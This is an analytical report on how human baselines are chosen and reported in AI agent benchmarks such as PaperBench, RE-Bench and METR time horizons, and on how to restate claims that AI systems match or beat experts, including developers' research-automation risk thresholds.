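- **AI assistance:** as on RE-Bench, people could use the AI tools of the time, such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, while o1 worked alone.
- **Unattended time:** if a participant's machine ran experiments overnight, those hours counted as work. The 48 hours are six times RE-Bench's eight-hour budget, but the participants may have spent much less than 48 hours actually working.
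- **Hardware:** people and agents were supposed to use an A10 GPU, but four of the twelve attempts used a faster A100 because of a shortage. Starace and colleagues expect this to have made little difference, since they ran everyone's final script on an A10. A faster GPU does let a person fit more experiments into 48 hours when machine time counts.

For the comparison, o1 worked for 36 hours using a scaffold that prevented it from stopping early. This setup was fairly strong, since in 12-hour runs across all 20 papers, o1 averaged 24.4% with this scaffold and 13.2% with one that let it decide when to finish.

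Starace and colleagues graded o1's work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. On the four papers, its score barely rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. The researchers suggest that people spent the early hours absorbing the paper, while o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and then failed to work out how to improve it.

### How much best of three adds

The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that "these researchers" achieved 41.4% after 48 hours. That figure is the average of the best attempt on each paper, though a reader would naturally take it as the average for all eight researchers.

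If individual scores on a paper roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected highest score of three independent attempts is

$$\mu + \frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma \approx \mu + 0.85\sigma$$

Taking the best of three attempts raises o1's score too. Starace and colleagues published three 12-hour o1 runs on each paper. On the three papers in the human baseline, those runs average 20.0%, but the best runs on each paper average 25.6%. The 26.6% in the headline comparison is higher than both, so it probably comes from the 36-hour runs, which the researchers averaged when they plotted o1's progress.

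The paper doesn't give the spread of the PhDs' scores, so we can only work out what their average would be under different assumptions:

| Assumed standard deviation between PhDs | Advantage from best of three | Implied average PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.2 points | 37.2% |
| 10 points | 8.5 points | 32.9% |
| 17.5 points | 14.8 points | 26.6% |

The average PhD would have matched o1 only if the standard deviation between PhDs' scores was about 17.5 points. The standard deviation between o1's runs on the same paper was about 6 points. Different people probably vary more than repeated runs of one model, but 17.5 points would be a lot. So the average PhD was probably ahead of o1, though by less than the published gap of 14.8 points.

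The researchers picked the leader after a week, whereas these calculations assume they picked the best of three finished attempts. Someone who started slowly might have overtaken that leader by 48 hours. If the correlation between early and final scores is $\rho$, the expected advantage falls to about $0.85\rho\sigma$. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, the advantage is 4.2 points instead of 8.5, which would put the average PhD at about 37%. Nobody can check the correlation, because the other attempts stopped after the first week.

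### Three papers or all twenty

Later papers usually report an agent's average over all 20 papers, but the PhDs' 41.4% covers only three. Their subjects are simulation-based inference, reinforcement learning, and keeping language models on topic, and tables of results usually label them "all-in-one", "fre" and "stay-on-topic". When a report gives a score for every paper, a reader can average those three rows:

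| System | Three human-baseline papers | All 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| o1, 12 hours | 20.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 33.1% | 29.5% |
| AiScientist with Gemini-3-Flash | 33.9% | 30.5% |
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | 31.1% | 33.7% |
| PhDs, best of three | 41.4% | Not measured |

The first two agents come from the original PaperBench experiments, and the other three from Chen and colleagues. Some agents score higher on the three papers than on the full set and others score lower, so no standard correction converts one score into the other. The choice of papers can also change how agents rank. AiScientist scores higher with GLM-5 on all 20 papers, but higher with Gemini-3-Flash on the three.

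Chen and colleagues mix the two sets of papers in their introduction, where they compare 21% for the best reported agent with 41% for PhDs. The 21% is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average over 20 papers. The agent scored 19.4% on the same papers as the PhDs, so the PhDs are still well ahead. But the gaps between people and agents are now smaller, so an error of three or four points matters more.

### Agent scores in 2026

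In 2026, reported PaperBench scores for leading agents range from about 30% to 95%. Most of that range comes from differences in what the evaluators graded:

| System | What was graded | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | Full benchmark, 20 papers | GPT-5.4 | 33.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Full benchmark, 20 papers | GPT-5.4 | 29.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Full task, 4 of 9 runs | Probably o3 | 40.1% |
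| Fable 5.1 | Full task, 7 of 9 runs | Probably o3 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full task, 9 of 9 runs | Probably o3 | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Code only, 20 papers | GLM-5.3 | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code only, 20 papers | GLM-5.3 | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Code only, 20 papers | GLM-5.3 | 86.9% |

The closest comparison with the PhDs comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents scored between 31.1% and 33.9% on the three shared papers. These scores are clearly below the best of three PhD attempts, but about level with the average PhD if the standard deviation between people was around 10 points. The agents had 24 hours per paper on a more powerful GPU than the PhDs had. GPT-5.4 graded the agents' work, whereas o3-mini graded the PhDs', and a difference in strictness between the two judges could easily shift scores by a few points.

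The results for GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *AgentTime* (2026), which studies whether agents can estimate and control their own running time. The paper kept PaperBench's judging code and rubrics. It also kept o3's context limit, which suggests that o3 was the judge. Astra's score of 40.1%, close to that of the PhDs, appears to average only the four of its nine runs that were graded. If the other five deserved zero, Astra's average would be 17.8%, well below Sol's 31.8%. If they went ungraded for a reason unrelated to their quality, 40.1% may be fair. *AgentTime* also stopped each agent's script after four hours on a fast H100 GPU, although the instructions told agents it could run for up to seven days on an A10. Agents that planned long experiments may have lost points as a result.

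The last three rows come from the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) and use PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades only the code requirements and never runs the code. The report's text names the variant, but its main table labels the row "PaperBench". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% on Code-Dev and 31.8% on the full task in *AgentTime*. Much of that gap probably comes from dropping the requirements that agents find hardest, though the judges and papers may differ too.

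A Code-Dev score does not reliably predict a full PaperBench score either. Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's scores on the two versions, so differences in Code-Dev scores accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in full scores.

Code-Dev scores also depend on the judge. Starace and colleagues compared several judges with human grading using F1, which penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed requirements and equals 1 for a perfect judge. On code requirements, o3-mini scored 0.72, GPT-4o-mini 0.59 and random grading 0.45. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to judge Code-Dev, so its results are much noisier than the originals.

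*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) uses 23 papers from PaperBench's public release but lets its baseline agent see the original authors' code. That suits the paper's purpose, testing a new format for publishing research, but it makes the agent's task much easier than the one the PhDs did.

### A claim to have passed the PhDs

*DeepCode* (2025) makes the most explicit claim to have outperformed the PhDs, concluding that its system surpasses "PhD-level human experts in reproduction accuracy". The system turns a paper into a detailed plan, writes the code file by file, and checks and corrects it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it averaged 75.9% on Code-Dev for the three human-baseline papers, compared with the PhDs' 72.4% for code.

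This comparison is careful in several ways. It uses the same three papers and the same judge model, and it compares code scores with code scores instead of using the PhDs' 41.4%. It also compares DeepCode's average over three trials with the best human attempts, which favours the humans.

The PhDs' 72.4% is a score for their code. Calling it "reproduction accuracy" is wrong because the graders never ran the code to see whether it reproduced anything. The PhDs were working on the full task, so they also spent time running experiments and trying to match the paper's results, which doesn't count directly towards a code score. They might have scored higher if they had been asked only for code.

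The lead is also small. DeepCode's score has a margin of plus or minus 4.5 points, so its range includes the PhDs' 72.4%. The human score comes from one attempt per paper, and the judge was less accurate on code than on the other requirements. The judge's mistakes would partly cancel out if they affected people and AI equally, but a language model might give higher scores to code in a familiar style.

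The model may also have seen solutions in training, as with MLE-bench, because the authors' code for almost all of the papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect the models available in early 2025 but warned that it could affect later ones, which would include Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence supports only the claim that an AI judge rated DeepCode's code about as highly as the best of three PhD attempts on three papers. Using the best attempt favoured the PhDs, so DeepCode probably wrote better code than the average participant, at least by this judge's standards.

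Newer models have probably moved further ahead on code. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* compares six of them, and all scored at least 83%, although they were tested on all 20 papers and graded by a different judge. On the full task, none of the agents with published scores for the three papers has reached 41.4%.

### Successors, and the lack of new human data

Nobody appears to have collected a new human baseline for PaperBench. *DeepCode* used the original PhDs' scores in December 2025, and Chen and colleagues cited them again in April 2026. Newer benchmarks have mostly changed the papers or the grading:

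- Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, generate rubrics automatically, which allows many more papers. Each of PaperBench's rubrics took several weeks to produce.
- *SA-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent's code is faithful to the meaning of the paper.
- *PaperBenchX* (2026) has 93 tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, many of which require specialist scientific software.

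Experts spent more than 1,000 hours building and checking the tasks in *PaperBenchX*, and ran their own solution to each one. This shows that the tasks are possible, but it isn't a human baseline, because the experts chose which result to reproduce and could revise the task if their solution failed. A baseliner would have to attempt a fixed task without seeing the rubric.

The best agent on *PaperBenchX* fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, meaning it scored above 90% on them. PaperBench's PhDs would also have done badly by this standard. Their scores on three papers averaged 41.4%, so at most one could have been above 90%. Without human attempts at the new tasks, we can't tell whether 13 out of 93 is far below what a specialist would manage in the same time.

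Cost helps explain the lack of new data. Three 48-hour attempts at each of PaperBench's 20 papers would take 2,880 hours. That would cost $288,000 at $100 an hour, the rate Starace and colleagues assume for expert graders. Stopping the weaker attempts early would reduce the cost, as would not paying experts for time when only the machine is working.

Regrading the PhDs' existing submissions with a newer judge would be far cheaper. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a 20-paper evaluation judged by GPT-5.4 at about $832. At that rate, regrading the three submissions behind the 41.4% would cost roughly $125. This would remove the difference in judges from comparisons with AiScientist and Codex, though the PhDs' score would still be a best of three.

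## Checking the wording of expert-level claims in published reports

When a report compares an agent with human experts on one of the four benchmarks, these are the people it means:

| Benchmark | People | Prior knowledge | Time, tools and pay | Statistic | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | Contractors with about five years' experience | New to the project | As fast as possible, mostly without AI tools, for hourly pay plus bonuses | Geometric mean of successful times | 228 software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, some with estimated times |
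| RE-Bench | Specialists from the same pool | New to the problem | Eight hours with AI tools, under the same pay scheme | Mean score, in METR's conversion | Seven machine learning engineering problems |
| MLE-bench | Every team that entered the contests | Unknown | Often weeks or months, with the methods of the day, for prizes in some contests | Leaderboard rank needed for a medal | 75 past Kaggle competitions |
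| PaperBench | Eight people with or pursuing machine learning PhDs | Confident of replicating their papers | Up to 48 hours with AI tools | Best of three attempts per paper, averaged | Three published papers |

A reader can use these answers to rewrite a claim as a single sentence:

> On [tasks], [agent] achieved [result] with [its time and tools], compared with [statistic] for [number and kind of people], who had [prior knowledge] and [time, tools and pay].

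For example, "AI trails PhDs at replicating research" becomes "When replicating three published papers, o1 averaged 26.6% in up to 36 hours. People with or pursuing machine learning PhDs averaged 41.4%, counting the best of three attempts per paper, and had up to 48 hours and AI tools." Reworded the same way, the claims about Kaggle Grandmasters and "the majority of human machine learning researchers" both become claims about teams that entered old Kaggle contests.

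Some reports don't contain enough information to complete the sentence, often because nobody did the task and someone instead estimated how long a person would take. METR also relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks, but it discloses how many are estimated. Three well-known reports from 2026 disclose much less.

### Anthropic's four to eight hours

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic writes that a skilled human researcher "would need four to eight hours to reach 4x", and concludes that Claude is now superhuman at this part of research.

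Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed anyone to get the range of four to eight hours. "Would need" sounds like an estimate, but a footnote describes a like-for-like comparison with a skilled human on the same task, which sounds like a measurement. The range might be the spread between several people or one engineer's guess. A careful restatement would be: "On one piece of training code, Mythos Preview achieved a 52x speed-up in an unstated time, and Anthropic says a skilled researcher would reach 4x in four to eight hours."

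The human figure is the time needed to reach a fixed target, while Claude's is a score with no time attached. We therefore can't tell how far a researcher would get in a week. The two multiples also make the gap look larger than it is, because speed-ups compound. Reaching 52x takes

$$\frac{\ln 52}{\ln 4} \approx 2.85$$

fourfold speed-ups in a row. A person who kept improving the code at Anthropic's estimated rate would get there in 11 to 23 hours. Most people would slow down once they had made the easy improvements, and some might never reach 52x, so Mythos Preview probably does beat what a skilled researcher could manage in a working day. But "52x against 4x" doesn't mean it is 13 times as good.

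The essay also describes an experiment in which people did do the work. Claude-powered agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model using supervision from a weaker one. The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

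Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean reaching 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean reaching 79.4%.

This comparison gives the number of people and their time, but not their experience. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many working hours. The costs may have been closer, since the agents' $18,000 would pay for 80 human hours at $225 an hour. Anthropic also says that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models and that people chose the problem and the scoring rubric.

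Another result in the essay is easy to misquote. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude Code, pursued a direction that sent the session off course. It showed Claude models, including Mythos Preview, the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

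These are real researchers with plenty of context, but Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. Any report that quotes the 64% needs to add "at moments when the researcher had taken a detour".

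The text around an estimate sometimes shows what kind of person the estimator had in mind. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a human would have needed four years, or a little over one working day per fix. Anthropic explains that solving other people's bugs is slow and that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar context in mind. The imagined human is therefore new to much of the code. Engineers who knew it well might be several times faster, as METR's maintainers were on their own repository.

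### The AI Security Institute's 20 hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which an attacker tries to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones and involves stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering software.

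AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that humans would need 20 hours for the whole attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. AISI doesn't say how it arrived at 20 hours, whether any human attempted the attack, or what kind of person it had in mind.

Accounts of the same evaluation can also differ on the number of hours. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026), a personal blog post, gives AISI's estimate for a human expert as 14 hours, 30% less than the figure on AISI's own page. AISI's page is the better source for its estimate.

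The 20-hour and 14-hour figures are not time horizons for Mythos Preview. METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to results from many tasks, and both figures are for a single task. The model also completed that task in only three of its ten attempts. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so its success rate on this network could be above or below half.

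The human estimate also depends on the test conditions. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. A person trying to avoid detection would work more slowly than one who could ignore it, and AISI doesn't say which of these it assumed in its 20-hour estimate. It does warn that it can't tell from the result whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

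The result could be restated as "On one simulated network without defenders, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours." That is still impressive, but it doesn't compare the model's success rate with anyone else's.

The same evaluation also uses "expert" to describe how difficult a challenge is. AISI sorts its capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text, into levels from non-expert to expert. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level. AISI gives no human success rate, so this result doesn't show whether the model did better or worse than specialists would under the same conditions. The 73% is evidence of progress between models, but it can't support the claim that the model "performs at expert level".

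### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works on well-defined research tasks while people direct it. Some of those tasks "would take a skilled researcher a few days".

OpenAI writes that it reached the goal "according to our measurements", but it doesn't report timing any researchers. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks that its own staff had given them, and grouped the tasks by its estimates of how long a person would take. Success rates generally rose from January to July. The results are useful evidence about OpenAI's daily work, and the tasks are probably more realistic than a benchmark's. But if the estimates are double the true times, a one-day task would be counted as a two-day task.

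OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, with 40 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 40 unclear results. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

In the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This fits the definition, since an intern works under direction. But a researcher who spends three hours steering an agent through a task that would have taken them eight hours saves at most five hours. These tasks are also shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

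The word "intern" is also confusing. The definition measures tasks by how long they take a skilled researcher, and an actual intern might need weeks for a three-day task. For its usage statistics, OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It doesn't say whether the "skilled researcher" in the definition could also be any member of that organisation.

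OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of how much it gets done, so the figure does not mean that agents did three times as much work as people. METR warns against a similar misreading of its time horizons, which measure how difficult a task is, not how long an AI spends on it.

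Of the four benchmark populations, PaperBench's PhDs are probably the closest to OpenAI's skilled researcher. They had up to 48 hours of working time, or six eight-hour days, on a well-defined research task. OpenAI created the benchmark, but this announcement includes no PaperBench score for the automated intern. Without a result like that, OpenAI can support this claim: "OpenAI judges that its agents, with human direction, can do some well-defined tasks that its staff chose to delegate and that would take a skilled researcher a few days."

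### When the experts are judges

In some studies, experts judge an agent's work instead of doing the task themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would review a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original tables paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

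The judges had spent months on the same questions, so it would be hard to find any with more context. That probably made them better at spotting weak arguments. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the problems. They also coauthored the study. The researchers acknowledge that judges in this position might behave differently from ordinary reviewers, and they released the reviews so that others could check them.

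The study had no human-written papers for comparison. When METR's maintainers reviewed AI-written code, they also reviewed human-written code, which showed how strict they were. NeurIPS reviewers are also strict, and their decisions are inconsistent. In two experiments, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A single rejection would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is worse than a researcher.

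Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are much more informative because they are far from the borderline. The agents' own AI reviewer also never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a full review.

Even so, the standard is a publishable paper that took people months to produce. Nobody asked a researcher to answer either question in six days, and most would probably fail. The agents may not have been short of time, though, since both finished with hours left and had spent less than half of their $3,000 budget for using the model. The best restatement is: "On two open-ended research questions, agents running Opus 4.8 for six days wrote papers that the original authors, who knew an AI had written them, scored 2 and 1 out of 6."

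Other systems have produced papers that passed blind peer review, and those claims need a different check: how many papers did the developer submit? A system called AI Scientist-v2 entered three papers in a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. If each AI-written paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted:

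$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The claim "An AI-written paper passed peer review" would be true even if reviewers rejected nine out of ten papers from the same system.

### Which people the risk thresholds name

AI developers also compare models with people to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for automating AI research. A model would meet one of them if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost.

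The other threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year. Doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Anthropic points out that this is much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers said it could be clearer.

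The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises "thresholds we can measure". As quoted in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps each of OpenAI's researchers as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold includes "a superhuman research-scientist agent", according to another post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. This wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

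Google DeepMind's critical capability level for the same risk uses a whole team as its yardstick.

| Threshold | People it names | Closest benchmark population | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | All of its research scientists and engineers | None | Staff know their projects and do every part of the job |
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career research engineer who assists each researcher | METR's machine learning contractors and RE-Bench specialists | Contractors lacked context, and nobody measured how much they would help a colleague |
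| OpenAI, Critical | Research scientists, whom the agent must surpass | None | PaperBench's PhDs replicated papers and didn't choose what to research |
| Google DeepMind | Any Google team that works on improving AI | None | A team shares context and divides up work, while baseliners worked alone |

Only OpenAI's High threshold has a plausible match. METR's contractors averaged about five years of experience, which is close to mid-career. But the threshold is about how much an assistant helps someone else, so even a perfect RE-Bench score wouldn't show that a model had reached it. To measure that help directly, OpenAI would have to give some researchers the model and others a human assistant, then compare both groups with how they worked in 2024. METR found in its latest trial that many developers refuse to work without AI, so that baseline is now hard to recreate.

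Surveys are easier. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. An extra engineer probably wouldn't quadruple a researcher's output, so a model with that effect at OpenAI might well exceed the High threshold. But Anthropic expects the true effect was somewhat smaller, and notes METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

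*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold isn't measurable, and proposes that OpenAI stop when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. This would replace a vague phrase with a number. It also calls for an independent body to do the measuring. But two months is more than 300 working hours, about twenty times the 16 hours above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR would need to time people on many tasks of that length, and until it does, OpenAI's decision would depend on estimates of how long contractors would take.

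### How developers connect test results to the thresholds

A developer that uses a benchmark to show that a model is below one of these thresholds needs to explain why the baseliners are a good guide to the people named in the threshold. The argument is easier when a model does badly, because a model that can't match a contractor on a self-contained problem probably can't replace a whole research team. This reasoning no longer applies once a model beats the human results, as happened with RE-Bench.

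Anthropic faced the same difficulty in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, meaning that scores were too high to provide much more information. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead. It argued that the overall risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers.

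This evidence is about the right people, and staff know what their junior colleagues do, including the parts that no benchmark covers. But it consists of the opinions of only 16 people. Even if all 16 had agreed, and Anthropic had chosen them at random, as many as one in six of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed.

The argument also works better for Anthropic's threshold of replacing its entire research staff than for its threshold of doubling the rate of progress. A model that can't do an entry-level researcher's job can't replace the entire staff, which includes entry-level researchers. But it could still double the rate of progress, for instance by writing code and running experiments so quickly that the existing staff achieve far more. Anthropic therefore needs evidence about the pace of progress, which no comparison with individual researchers can provide. In its system card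 for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic refers to a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Measuring progress against that threshold requires a record of past progress and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computing power.

System cards still contain human times, and readers sometimes draw strong conclusions from them. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* cites the Mythos Preview system card as reporting that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. The post infers that the model's 50% time horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. With only three tasks, however, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 9% to 99%. The phrase "would take" also raises the same doubt as in Anthropic's essay, so the next step is to check the card for whether anyone spent those 40 hours.

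## Choosing and disclosing the reference humans for a new evaluation

Anyone commissioning a new human baseline should start from the decision it will inform, because that determines whom to test.

Some of the risk thresholds depend on whether a model could replace an AI laboratory's researchers. The best reference population for testing this is those researchers, working on projects they already know. If they can't spare the time, outside specialists are the next best, preferably with a few paid days to learn the project first.

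A biosecurity team may instead want to know whether a model would help a novice do something dangerous. That requires testing novices, some with the model and some with only the tools they already have, such as web search. An expert baseline is still useful, because a model that scores far below experts probably can't give a novice expert-level help. But even if the model beats experts on a test, a novice may not be able to ask it the right questions or carry out its answers.

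Tracking general progress calls for a broad sample of people and tasks that most of them can attempt.

A non-expert baseline is fine if it is clearly labelled. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compares language models with 300 senior medical students from Shandong and calls the result a medical-student reference. Six students, assigned at random, answered each of the 1,737 questions. A hospital that wanted to compare the models with psychiatrists could tell from the label that it would need a different baseline.

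### Proposals for a standard reference population

Results are hard to compare if every evaluator picks different people. For METR's time horizons, Kwa and colleagues used domain specialists without prior context on the tasks. The best argument for this choice is that most people can't do the tasks at all. Hours of specialist work are also meaningful to a manager who hires specialists. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose a different population in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, but even they say that such a scale makes comparisons between AI and people more meaningful.

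The main drawback of specialist baselines is that they are hard to compare between fields, because an hour of a machine learning engineer's work and an hour of a lawyer's have no common measure of difficulty. Two specialist baselines in the same field can also differ a lot, because evaluators tend to use the specialists they can reach.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The people and the AI systems would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, covering ten abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning. A system's score for each ability would be the percentage of people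 it beats.

Comparing a system with the general population suits claims about general intelligence, which are about people in general rather than engineers. Reporting a separate percentile for each ability also shows weaknesses that an average would hide. For example, a system might beat 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning new skills.

But a representative sample contains very few specialists. Suppose one adult in 2,000 could solve a particular machine learning problem. The chance that a sample of 1,000 adults includes nobody who could solve it is

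$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.61$$

A model that solved the problem would probably beat the whole sample, whether it was as good as a recent graduate or the best researcher in the world. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They also say cognitive tests can't replace tests of the work a system will do. The education requirement also leaves out many of the world's adults.

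Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world population. They object to samples of people who are simply easy to get, such as graduate students and collaborators. They would instead rate each test question by $p$, the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly, and convert that share to a level:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Such a scale would remain usable if any particular benchmark were replaced. It would also make tests of different abilities comparable, and could cover benchmarks that no human has taken.

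Nobody can test the world population, so Romero and colleagues start from published results, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. They then use a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, taking account of age, schooling, language and other factors. To check this method, they had language models predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's results, and they report low errors for the best versions. This is encouraging, but it only tests predictions about people who took the tests.

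The scale would also be least reliable for specialist work. If 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people could do a task, it would be at level 4, and if only 80,000 could, it would be at level 5. School test results provide very little evidence about which level is right. The calibration also uses only text questions, which are very different from a two-day engineering task.

For agent benchmarks in machine learning, specialists are therefore still the most useful reference population. Ying and colleagues call for larger and more robust human samples, but they accept that their recommendations may not apply in the same way to benchmarks set at the level of the best experts. An evaluator who uses specialists can still follow the broader proposals by publishing the whole distribution of human results instead of one "expert" score.

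### Recruiting people and setting their conditions

A CV doesn't show whether someone can do the tasks, so a short paid test is useful too, as long as its problems aren't in the benchmark. Selecting people by their benchmark scores would reward luck as well as skill. It also helps to recruit through several routes, and to record how many applicants failed the test, because the best tenth of applicants is a very different population from the best nine-tenths.

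The next choice is how many people should attempt each task. Suppose one person's time on a task typically differs from the true average by a factor of 2. With $n$ people, the geometric mean of their times typically differs by a factor of

$$2^{1/\sqrt{n}}$$

A typical overestimate is 100% with one person, about 50% with three and about 25% with ten, so the first two extra people reduce it more than the next seven do.

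Three people per task is reasonable for measuring a trend across many tasks. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors reports that adding random noise to the human times had little effect on the results. But three people are too few to measure how reliably humans complete a particular task, because the only possible success rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

The total number of people matters too. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, three people attempted each of 30 randomly chosen tasks. Only seven people took part, so each did about 13 tasks on average, and one unusually fast searcher could have affected the human results on nearly half of the 30 tasks.

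The time budget should be long enough for most competent people to finish. A pilot with two or three people who won't take part in the main baseline is the best way to set it, because experts' estimates can be wrong. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of consulting, banking and legal work, had experts redo 96 tasks that they had neither written nor reviewed. The estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours, but people took 1.37. The estimates were therefore about 24% too high. (The paper's own figure of 33% compares the measured times with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours.)

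Saving people's work after two, four and eight hours takes almost no effort and lets the evaluator compare it with an agent's work at each point. Otherwise, the evaluator has to choose one time limit, which may not be the one readers care about.

Whether to let the reference humans use AI also depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A company that wants to replace staff who use coding agents should compare the model with people who use coding agents. A comparison with unaided people shows what AI can do relative to human skill alone. If the budget allows both, randomly assigning people to the two conditions makes the results easier to compare.

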